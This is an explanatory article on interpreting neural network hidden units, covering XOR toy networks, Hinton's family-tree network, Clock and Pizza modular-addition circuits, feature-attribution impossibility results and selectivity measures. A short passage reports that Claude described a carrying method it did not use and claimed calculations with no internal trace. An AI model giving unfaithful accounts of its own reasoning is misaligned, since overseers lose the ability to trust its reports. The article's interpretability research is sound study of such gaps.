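# Interpreting hidden units of neural networks: what an activation detects

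## Hidden units and their activations

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. It does this in stages, called layers. The first layer computes a list of numbers from the input, and each later layer computes a new list from the previous one. The last list is the output. Each number in the earlier lists comes from one hidden unit, also called a neuron. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what each hidden unit responds to, and the trained network includes no description of what its units do. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work, have therefore long studied individual units and tried to describe what makes each one respond.

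### What a unit computes

The arithmetic inside a unit is short. The unit receives a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a number of its own (a weight), adds up the products, and adds one further constant, the bias b. The result is the unit's pre-activation, z:

z = w · x + b

The dot stands for the multiplying and adding. A fixed function f then turns z into the activation, which is the number the unit passes on to the next layer:

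a = f(z) = f(w · x + b)

Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, give an example with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1) the pre-activation is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87. Their first choice of f is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and it gives an activation of 0.70. A simpler and very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

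ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the same unit with a ReLU would output 0.87. The activation function f must be nonlinear, because if every unit output only its weighted sum, a stack of many layers could compute nothing more than a single layer can.

Training sets the weights and biases by comparing the network's outputs with the desired ones on many examples and adjusting each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, and only the activations change from one input to the next.

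*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) calls units "hidden" when the task does not specify their actual or desired states. The data fix the values of the input units, and the training examples fix the targets for the output units, but nothing outside the network fixes the values of the units in between. The learning procedure must determine when those units should be active, which, according to the paper, "amounts to deciding what these units should represent".

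### A network small enough to read

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). It should output 1 when exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise, a function that logicians call exclusive or. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single threshold unit cannot compute it. Such a unit in effect draws a straight line across the square formed by the four possible inputs, and no straight line has (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other. Two hidden units are enough to get round the problem. The solution that Jurafsky and Martin present, call it network A, comes down to three formulas:

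h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

Both hidden units have weights 1 and 1, and they differ only in their bias, which is 0 for h1 and −1 for h2. The network computes the following on the four inputs.

| Input (x1, x2) | Pre-activation of h1 | Activation of h1 | Pre-activation of h2 | Activation of h2 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
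| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The activation of h1 is the number of inputs that are on. The activation of h2 is 0 in the first three rows and 1 in the last, so h2 detects when both inputs are on. The whole network therefore counts the inputs that are on and subtracts two if both are.

Neither hidden unit distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0). Discarding the information about which input was on makes the output unit's task possible. The pre-activation of h2 does distinguish "none on" (−1) from "one on" (0), but the ReLU maps both to 0. A statement about what h2 responds to can therefore be true of its activation and false of its pre-activation.

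The readings also depend on the inputs being 0 or 1. If the input is (2, 0), h2 outputs 1 even though the second input is off. "Both on" is a good summary of h2 for the four combinations of 0 and 1, but for any other input one has to go back to the formula. That is easy with two weights and a bias, but nobody can interpret the formula of a unit with thousands of weights, most of them leading back to other hidden units.

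### Units in image networks and language models

Most image networks whose units researchers have interpreted are convolutional. In these, a unit's weights form a small filter, which the network applies at every position of the picture. This produces a grid of activations, one per position, called a feature map or activation map. The filter and its map together are a channel. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) notes that some researchers call the whole channel a neuron, while others use the word for a single position in the map. Treating the channel as the unit makes more sense for interpretation, because its weights are the same everywhere, so a pattern that activates it in one corner of the picture will also activate it in another. For example, the textbook chapter *Learned Features* shows channel 750 of an image classifier's inception_4e layer, whose map tends to be high where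 there is a dog. The classifier Inception V1 has over 5,000 channels in nine convolutional layers.

Language models need a little more machinery. Nearly all of them are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a long list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. This list is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as a running sum. It starts as a list that stands for the token itself, and each layer then adds two contributions:

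stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention block brings in information from other tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's position separately and has one hidden layer, usually wider than the stream. When people talk about a language model's neurons, they mean the units of this hidden layer.

An MLP neuron computes its activation from the residual stream at one position. The network multiplies that activation by a list of output weights belonging to the neuron, and adds the product to the stream. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses this definition for models that handle both images and text, and *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) writes the output of the whole MLP accordingly, as a sum over its neurons:

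MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here each a is an activation and each v is one neuron's vector (a list of numbers), which is fixed after training. For each token, the text determines how much of each vector is added to the stream.

In the older design the activation is f(w · x), as in network A, with a ReLU or a smoothed version of it for f. Many recent models use a gated neuron instead, which computes two weighted sums and multiplies them. The Llama, OLMo and Qwen3 models use a variety known as SwiGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, write what one of them adds to the residual stream as

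Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out

with Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). The first two factors are single numbers, and their product is the activation. The third is the neuron's fixed output vector. Swish is one of the smoothed versions of the ReLU: far above zero it is close to z, far below zero it is close to 0, and just below zero it dips slightly negative. Google's Gemma 2 models replace Swish with a similar curve and are otherwise built the same way. In the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines, x is the residual stream after a rescaling step, and the second weighted sum passes through no bend of its own.

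Suppose the gate sum is 2 and the other sum is −3. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron subtracts about 5.3 times its output vector from the stream. A ReLU neuron cannot do this because its activation is never negative. Positive and negative activations of a gated neuron may therefore need separate interpretations.

MLP activations are usually chosen as the units, rather than entries in the residual stream or the MLP's output, because the bend f acts on each activation separately, while each of those entries is a sum over thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues found some evidence for this choice. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, on a task in which it must continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They looked for the smallest set of components that would preserve the model's preference for the right verb when they set all the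 other components to their average values. The sets of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than the sets of entries in the MLP's output. With a better method for choosing neurons, about 200 were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference.

That is about as compact as the paper's result from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express a layer's activations using a larger learned dictionary. The task is a narrow piece of grammar, and finding a small set of neurons does not mean anyone can describe the set in words. Still, the result makes single neurons a reasonable place to look.

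### The family trees of 1986

People asked what hidden units stand for almost as soon as they had a good way of training them. The 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues made back-propagation, still the standard method for working out how to adjust the weights, widely known. One of its demonstrations was a network that learned two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Each fact linked two people by one of twelve relationships, such as father, aunt or nephew. There were 104 facts in all. Given the first person and the relationship, the network had to produce the second person.

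The network had 24 input units for the first person, one for each member of the two families, and 12 for the relationship. For any question, exactly one unit in each input group was on. The person inputs fed a group of six hidden units, and the relationship inputs fed another group of six. Both hidden groups fed a central layer of 12 hidden units, which fed a layer of six, which fed 24 output units, one for each person. When the inputs are "Colin" and "aunt", the network should turn on two outputs, because Colin has two aunts.

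With this coding, the input contains no information about a person beyond their identity. Colin's input unit is as different from his sister Charlotte's as it is from an Italian grandfather's. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, a companion paper on the same network, Hinton (1986) explains that he chose the coding to make the problem hard by removing every cue that might have suggested the right features.

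After 1,500 passes through 100 of the triples, the weights from the 24 person inputs to the first six hidden units showed what several of those units detected. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units ignored that distinction, so an English person and the corresponding Italian produced nearly the same pattern of activations. Unit 2 encoded a person's generation, and Hinton adds that its activation was intermediate for the middle generation, so this one unit distinguished three generations in order. Unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. The input did not include nationality, generation or branch, but these features helped the network get the answers right, since a person's husband, for example, belongs to the same generation.

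None of the six units encoded the person's sex, which is probably the first thing a human would have written down. Hinton's explanation is that every relationship word in the set already determines the sex of the answer (anyone's aunt is a woman), so the sex of the first person adds no information. One of the six units on the relationship side encoded only the sex of the answer.

The weights are better evidence here than they would normally be, because only one person input is on at a time. A hidden unit's pre-activation for Colin is therefore the weight from Colin's input, plus any bias. This made the picture of the weights a complete record of how each unit responded to every person in the input set. The method works only in the first hidden layer, and only with inputs of this kind. Deeper in a network, the weights connect to earlier hidden units whose meaning is also unknown, so the interpreter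 has to run the network on many inputs and record the unit's activations.

The network's results on the four triples held back from training are weaker evidence. Hinton trained the network twice from different random starting weights, and it got all four right in one run and three in the other. It also tended slightly to activate the corresponding person in the other family, as one would expect if the two families shared most of their code. But four test cases are very few, and they test the whole network, so they cannot show that the later layers used unit 2 for what it seemed to encode.

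Hinton proposed describing a unit by the set of people for which it is active, to avoid awkward questions about whether a network really understands what "old" means. Each unit then divides the people into two groups, and a unit is good if its division helps to express the regularities of the domain. He conceded in a footnote that units with intermediate activations, such as unit 2 with its three steps, do not divide people so cleanly.

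The family-tree network leaves open two questions that also apply to a channel in an image classifier or a neuron in Llama. Why look at the units when we can check the network's answers against the family trees? And what has to be true of unit 2 for it to count as detecting generation?

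## The argument for interpreting activations and not only inputs and outputs

Hinton's family-tree network had only 104 facts to get right, and he could have checked every one without looking at a hidden unit. The argument for looking at the hidden units anyway has four premises.

Premise 1: Networks that produce the same outputs on every tested input can compute those outputs in different ways.

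Premise 2: The difference can matter on inputs that nobody has tested.

Premise 3: In a layered network, everything that the output owes to the input passes through the activations in between.

Premise 4: People can describe those activations in terms they understand.

If all four premises are true, someone who explains a network's activations can learn things about it that testing leaves open. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, and small examples are enough to show that premises 1 and 2 can be true. Most of the disagreement is about premise 4 and about whether activations are the right thing to describe.

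### Same answers, different computations

Network A, the exclusive-or network in which one hidden unit counts the inputs that are on and the other detects when both are, is only one solution to its problem. Network B solves it by subtraction:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

Its first hidden unit is active when only x1 is on, and its second when only x2 is on. The table compares the two networks on the task's four valid inputs, then on two inputs outside the task.

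| Input (x1, x2) | A: h1, h2 | A: output | B: h1, h2 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2, 1 | 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks give identical outputs on zeros and ones, so no test of outputs within the task can distinguish them, but their activations can. Network A has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while network B's activations depend on which input is on. More generally, A's output depends only on the sum of its inputs, and B's only on the difference between them.

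Nobody trained A or B, but training does produce such pairs, as *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows. The researchers trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a clock with 59 hours. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. In the networks they analysed most closely, training had arranged the numbers in circles, like the numerals on a dial, and they found two ways of adding with such a circle.

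The paper calls one of them the Clock, in which the network adds the angles of the two numbers. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, where 1 is. Adding angles this way takes multiplication, because the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum multiply the sines and cosines of its parts. A transformer's attention block can do this multiplication.

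The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at 15°, half the angle of the answer. The pairs 11 and 2, and 6 and 7, also add up to 1, and their midpoints lie on the same line. Every possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. This requires absolute values, which ReLUs can easily compute.

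Both kinds of network reach perfect accuracy. The Clock network was a one-layer transformer with ordinary attention, and the Pizza network was the same transformer with its attention held constant. Their raw scores for a candidate answer c, called logits, follow different formulas:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. Both scores are highest when c is the right answer. But the Pizza score has an extra factor that shrinks when a and b are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines cross. When the researchers reduced the constant-attention network's number codes to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

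These networks give the same answers but with different scores. Someone with access to all the scores could have told the networks apart without looking inside them, though it would have been hard to know what pattern to look for.

The two computations may also be less different than they appear. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) concluded that a Pizza network and a Clock network both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for determining a number from its remainders. On that description, the two networks use low-level variants of one algorithm.

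Both descriptions could be right, since they differ in level of detail, but they support different predictions. With only one circle left, the Pizza network was right on 32.8% of sums, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula gives a reason to expect the Pizza network's accuracy to depend on the difference, but the shared description alone does not.

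Two networks that draw the same skull provide a cleaner example of premise 1. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) used networks that take a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and output that pixel's colour. The finished picture therefore shows all of the network's outputs. Plotting a hidden unit's activation at every pixel gives a similar picture for that unit.

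The original skull network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked, with no fixed target. The researchers rearranged this network into regular layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it in the conventional way to reproduce the original's output. The resulting skull looks identical to the original.

The hidden units of the two networks look nothing alike. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the overall shape of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained copy contains a patchwork of patterns, and the picture becomes symmetric only at the output layer, after 12 layers of computation. The copy still looked disordered when the researchers examined the main directions of variation instead of single units, which is evidence against the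 same order being present but spread across combinations of units. These are tiny networks that draw one picture each, and the bred one came from a very unusual search process, so the comparison shows that such differences can exist but not how common they are.

A language model can also be asked how it got its answer, and its explanation is another output to examine. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's model Claude uses parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path roughly estimates the sum, another determines its last digit exactly, and together they produce 95. Yet when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

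Here the correct answer and the explanation agree, and neither reveals the paths that the researchers found. Anthropic states that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The finding is better evidence that the two paths exist than that nothing like carrying happens anywhere in the model. Other language models may well add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that the models represent numbers along a kind of helix, and proposed that they add with a version of the Clock algorithm.

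The reasoning a model writes out before its answer can also mislead. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but Anthropic found no evidence of that calculation inside the model.

### Inputs that nobody has tested

Networks A and B can give different outputs when the inputs are not all 0 or 1. At (2, 0), network A outputs 0 and network B outputs 2. They also disagree at (0.5, 0.5), even though 0.5 lies between the tested values. The four original tests don't reveal these disagreements, but anyone who knows that A uses the sum of the inputs and B uses the difference can predict both results.

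The larger examples do not really support premise 2, because neither pair of networks has any untested inputs within its task. The Clock and Pizza networks get all 3,481 sums of two numbers modulo 59 right, and the skull networks give the same output at every pixel.

Kumar and colleagues showed how the skull networks differ by varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the bred network, one weight controls the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink, and the picture still looks like a skull. In the trained copy, changing a weight produces meaningless distortions. The researchers chose sweeps that showed each network at its best, and released the rest. The difference gives anyone who intends to edit a network or train it further a good reason to look inside it, which is separate from the reason in premise 2.

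The same paper gives a counting example from a real model, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. In all three trials, GPT-3 correctly said that 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers make 9 things. Asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it wrongly said 10 animals all three times. The researchers infer that the model used different mechanisms for adding in different contexts. That is plausible, but they found the failure by asking questions, without looking inside the model. They acknowledge that such lapses are harder to find in newer models, but fairly point out that the skull copy has none.

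Running more tests is enough when a network has a small set of possible inputs, but not for a language model. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10^47 different inputs, and testers can only try the ones they think of. An explanation of the activations can suggest other inputs to test, though it does not replace testing. For example, if network A uses only the sum of its inputs, then (0.5, 0.5) should give the same output as (1, 0), and one more test can check this.

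Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) raise a more awkward objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers essay. They point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long. Compressing that much loses the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the dangerous ones. On this view, a readable explanation will fail on the very inputs for which premise 2 needs it.

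Network A supports the objection, since "both on" describes its second hidden unit perfectly on the four permitted inputs but fails at (2, 0). The objection therefore holds against any claim that a set of short descriptions can guarantee how a network will behave. It is weaker against using descriptions to find particular failures, because an explanation can identify one weakness without covering everything else.

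### Why scores for input features do not fill the gap

Feature attribution is an easier way to go beyond looking only at outputs. It scores each feature of the input by how much it contributed to the result. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, starts from a reference input, swaps in the actual features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the output that each feature causes.

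Suppose the reference is (0, 0) and the input consists of zeros and ones. Then SHAP runs the network only on zeros and ones, where A and B have identical outputs, so it assigns the same scores for both networks. We therefore can't tell from the scores which of the two computations a network performs.

One might still hope that they would describe the network's behaviour near the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large class of methods they need not. The theorem covers any method with two properties. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output on the reference inputs:

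score₁ + score₂ + … = f(x) − average of f on the reference inputs

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a straight path from the reference to the input.

Both methods' scores must add up to the difference in output between two distant points, so they give little information about how the output changes near either one. In network A, the output is 0 at the reference (0, 0) and 0.5 at (1.5, 0). Only x1 differs between the two, so both methods give it the whole score of 0.5. Raising x1 further lowers the output, to 0.4 at x1 = 1.6, although the positive score seems to indicate the opposite. At (2, 0) the output is 0 again, so x1 gets a score of 0, even though moving it slightly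 in either direction changes the output.

According to the theorem, for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, users of such a method cannot in general do better than random guessing at questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the model responds to the feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They cite an analysis of clinical trials in which researchers relied on this kind of inference, taking scores close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's result.

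*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when input features are correlated. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which is roughly that equally good models can disagree about which of two features matters more. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then either change between models or leave the pair unranked. This is premise 1 in terms of features.

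None of this proves that one must look at hidden units. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model many times on inputs near the one of interest, which still examines only inputs and outputs. They also note that the plain gradient does answer questions about very small changes to the input. Their theorem rules out a popular shortcut, but researchers can still test the model further, examine its hidden units, or do both.

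### What passes through a layer

Premise 3 needs little evidence. Divide a network into two parts at one of its layers. The first part, p, computes the layer's activations h from the input x, and the second part, q, computes the output from those activations alone:

h = p(x), y = q(h)

If two inputs produce the same activations, they must produce the same output, because the activations are q's only input. In network A, (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give the activations 1 and 0, so the output unit gives the same output for both, whatever its weights are.

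The premise holds only for a complete layer. In a transformer, a study of one layer's neurons alone always leaves out a route from input to output, because information can bypass those neurons through the residual stream. A complete set of activations would include the whole residual stream at every token position, since later attention blocks can use information from earlier tokens.

The activations contain everything that affects the output, but they can also contain information that doesn't affect it. In Network B, for example, the hidden units distinguish "only x1 is on" from "only x2 is on", but the output unit adds their two activations, which removes the distinction. An interpreter could describe both hidden units correctly and still wrongly conclude that the network's output depends on which input was on.

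### Weights instead of activations

Some researchers conclude from this that activations are the wrong thing to interpret. Activations depend on both the network and the data it is given, so a pattern in them may come from either. For example, if a data set has two inputs and one is always the square of the other, the activations will lie along a curve even if the network never uses this relationship, and an interpreter may mistake the curve for something the network has learned. The method of description can also add structure. If later layers use language and tone separately, a dictionary built to use as few entries as possible may still have single entries for "formal French" and "casual English", because one combined entry replaces two.

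An experiment by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, bears directly on this worry. They took the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made versions with random weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of both the trained and the random models. For a sample of the dictionary entries, another language model wrote a description of the text that activated each entry. It then used the description to judge whether the entry was active on the tokens marked in a set of examples.

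In many settings the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. In a control, the researchers replaced each token's code with new random noise at each occurrence, and the scores dropped nearly to chance. Descriptions can therefore score well even if the network has learned nothing, though high scores do seem to require that regularities in the text reach the activations.

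A good score of this kind is therefore not evidence that an interpreter has found a learned computation, though it doesn't rule out that there are some to find. In the random networks, most entries at every depth were active on only one token or a handful of tokens, whereas in the trained networks, entries became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers had learned something more abstract. As Heap and colleagues point out, the descriptions of the random networks may even be correct, because a random network passes on much of the structure of its input. The experiment tested dictionary entries, not single neurons. Its practical lesson is to run the same procedure on a random network before claiming a result.

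Weights look like a better choice because they stay the same whatever the input. The most developed attempt to interpret them is parameter decomposition, which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) pursued with a method based on attributions and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made more practical. The recent versions write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

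W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of the direction v is present in the incoming activations and adds that amount of the direction u to the outgoing activations. The terms should add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a version of this to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They added the requirement that, on each input, the unneeded terms can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without spoiling the output, even when an adversary picks the most damaging combination. They used the result to edit by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions. They object that activation-based methods replace a network's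 layers with simpler functions of a different form, which makes it hard to relate the explanation to the weights that do the computing, or to tell how the model will behave on a different kind of data.

The reply is that weights alone do not determine which computations take place on real inputs, so both sides need to run the network. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, rewritten as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set. This connection is a side effect of squeezing many connections through a narrow residual stream, and other connections reliably override it. Anyone reading only the weights would mistake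 it for something the model had learned.

Such connections are common. When the researchers removed the 70% that least affected the model's predictions for real text, its average prediction error, measured in nats, rose by only 0.01. Helpful and harmful connections occurred across the whole range of magnitudes, so the researchers could not use size to tell which ones mattered. They had to run the model on about 537 million tokens to find out.

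Parameter decomposition has the same dependence built in, because which terms the network needs can only be decided for a particular input. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix can be split up in many ways, and they use activations to choose among them. Their method ties each term to one activation feature that the term reads or writes.

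They tested it by showing a language model, acting as judge, five examples and asking it to pick the odd one out. One term was active on four of the examples, and a different term was active on the fifth. For terms their method found in a weight matrix from Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, the judge was right 62% of the time. For terms from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it was right 20% of the time, which is no better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which its developers had demonstrated only on a much smaller model, but it suggests that activations supply information that is hard to get from the weights.

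The best evidence for the other side is a method that finds directions without using any inputs. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) search near a neuron's weights for directions that strongly favour a small set of vocabulary tokens. They treat each direction as one part of what the neuron does. In head-to-head comparisons, their neuron descriptions won two to three times as often as activation-based ones.

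The individual directions were checked using texts written by a language model, some matching a direction's description and some not. A description passed if the matching texts activated the neuron more. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the descriptions passed 71% of the time, against 49% for the better of two methods based on sparse autoencoders. Weights can therefore be an excellent source of hypotheses. But each hypothesis was tested against the neuron's activation, and the descriptions drew partly on text that activated the neuron.

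An interpreter therefore has good reason to use both weights and activations, since the weights determine what a network could do with any input and the activations show what it does with the inputs it receives. The critics are right, however, that a pattern in the activations is only a candidate until someone has checked that later layers use it.

### Whether people can describe the activations

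Some good cases support the remaining premise, premise 4. Hinton could read nationality and generation off the family-tree units, and Zhong and colleagues could write the Pizza network's scores as one line of trigonometry. But only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers did. They left a detailed analysis of the others for later. So even for clock arithmetic, most of the trained networks had no such description when the paper appeared.

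The skull copy is a harder case, since the researchers had a complete picture of every hidden unit and still saw mostly disorder. In language models, the amount of work is also an obstacle. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that understanding the paths it had found took a few hours of human effort per prompt, for prompts of only tens of words.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think one should expect this. They argue that a neural network is a complex system with a huge number of weakly interacting parts, and that scientists do not understand such systems by starting from the smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider it only an assumption that models contain processes small enough for people to understand. They also say the field has a poor record, and cite Google DeepMind's announcement in March 2025 that it was giving sparse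 autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' text. They add that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part.

The analogy is a fair warning about single neurons, but it does not support studying only inputs and outputs. Meteorologists ignore single molecules, but they still measure pressure and temperature throughout the atmosphere instead of only comparing forecasts with the weather. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend something similar for AI. Their preferred approach, representation engineering, interprets patterns of activation across many neurons, and they report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. They therefore agree with the researchers they criticise that what lies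 between input and output should be interpreted, and disagree about how large the interpreted parts should be.

Bushnaq and colleagues have since used a bottom-up description to make a predictable edit to a language model, though a very small one. The evidence so far supports a weaker version of premise 4, that people can describe some activations in some networks. The section "Units with several meanings" covers whether this is often true of single units.

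## What it takes for a unit to detect something

In the weakest sense, a unit detects a concept if its activation is correlated with the concept. Unit 2 of Hinton's family-tree network detects generation in this sense, because it had a different activation for each generation. A stricter definition also requires the unit to be selective, responding to nearly every instance of the concept and to little else. A definition can also require that later layers use the response as a sign of the concept. Many philosophers add that the unit must be able to respond in error when the concept is absent, causing later layers to process the input as if the concept were present.

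The two exclusive-or networks show that a unit can meet some of these conditions without meeting them all. In network A, h2 meets every condition for detecting "both inputs are on", including the possibility of error, since (2, 0) also activates it. In network B, h1 is a perfect indicator that only x1 is on, but it fails the condition of use because the output unit uses it only to compute whether exactly one input is on.

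Correlation alone is a very weak standard for detection. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review of what several fields mean by "representation", point out that by this standard a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. They also distinguish carrying information from carrying it in a usable format. For example, the signals that leave the eye contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them much further before it can easily read the object's identity. Some correlations are also accidental. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for spurious correlations between activations and properties.

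### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

A unit outputs a number, so one has to choose a threshold before one can say that it "fires". Three measures then describe how well its firings match a concept:

sensitivity (or recall) = share of the concept's instances on which the unit fires

specificity = share of all other inputs on which the unit does not fire

precision = share of the unit's firings on which the concept is present

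Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of inputs, and a unit fires on 90% of those and 2% of the rest. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 98%, so the unit sounds like a good detector. For 10,000 inputs, the counts are as follows.

| | Unit fires | Unit does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Concept absent | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All inputs | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

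The precision is 90/288, or about 31%, so more than two thirds of the firings are on inputs without the concept. These inputs are 99 times as common as inputs with it, so even a small error rate on them produces more firings than the concept does. To reach a precision of 90% at the same sensitivity, the unit could fire on only 10 of the 9,900 inputs without the concept, or about 0.1%.

An interpreter could easily miss this by looking only at the strongest firings. If the top 20 all come from inputs with the concept, the unit will look like a perfect detector. The choice of probe dataset can also hide the problem, because the same unit has a precision of about 98% when half of the inputs contain the concept.

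### Object detectors in an image classifier

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found a real case more extreme than this example. They studied AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They recorded the activations of over 5,000 units in its last three hidden layers on the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly, and compared several selectivity measures that other researchers had used.

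One was precision among the 60 photographs that activated a unit most. In earlier work, Zhou and colleagues had called a unit an object detector if people gave more than 75% of its top 60 images the same label. Gale and colleagues used the photographs' class labels instead. Another measure, class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), compares averages:

CCMAS = (mean for the class − mean for all others) / (mean for the class + mean for all others)

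A unit's class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) can be high even if the unit doesn't respond to most of the class. If a unit outputs 100 on a tenth of the class, 0 on the rest of the class, and an average of 0.5 on all other inputs, its class mean is 10 and its CCMAS is 9.5/10.5, or about 0.90.

The researchers also used measures from signal detection, which count both misses and false alarms. Informedness is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and maximum informedness is its highest value at any threshold. One unit in the first fully connected layer, fc6.1199, whose preferred class was the Monarch butterfly, shows how much the choice of measure affects whether a unit counts as a detector.

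| Measure for unit fc6.1199 | Result |
|---|---|
| Precision among its top 60 photographs | 0.98 |
| CCMAS | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
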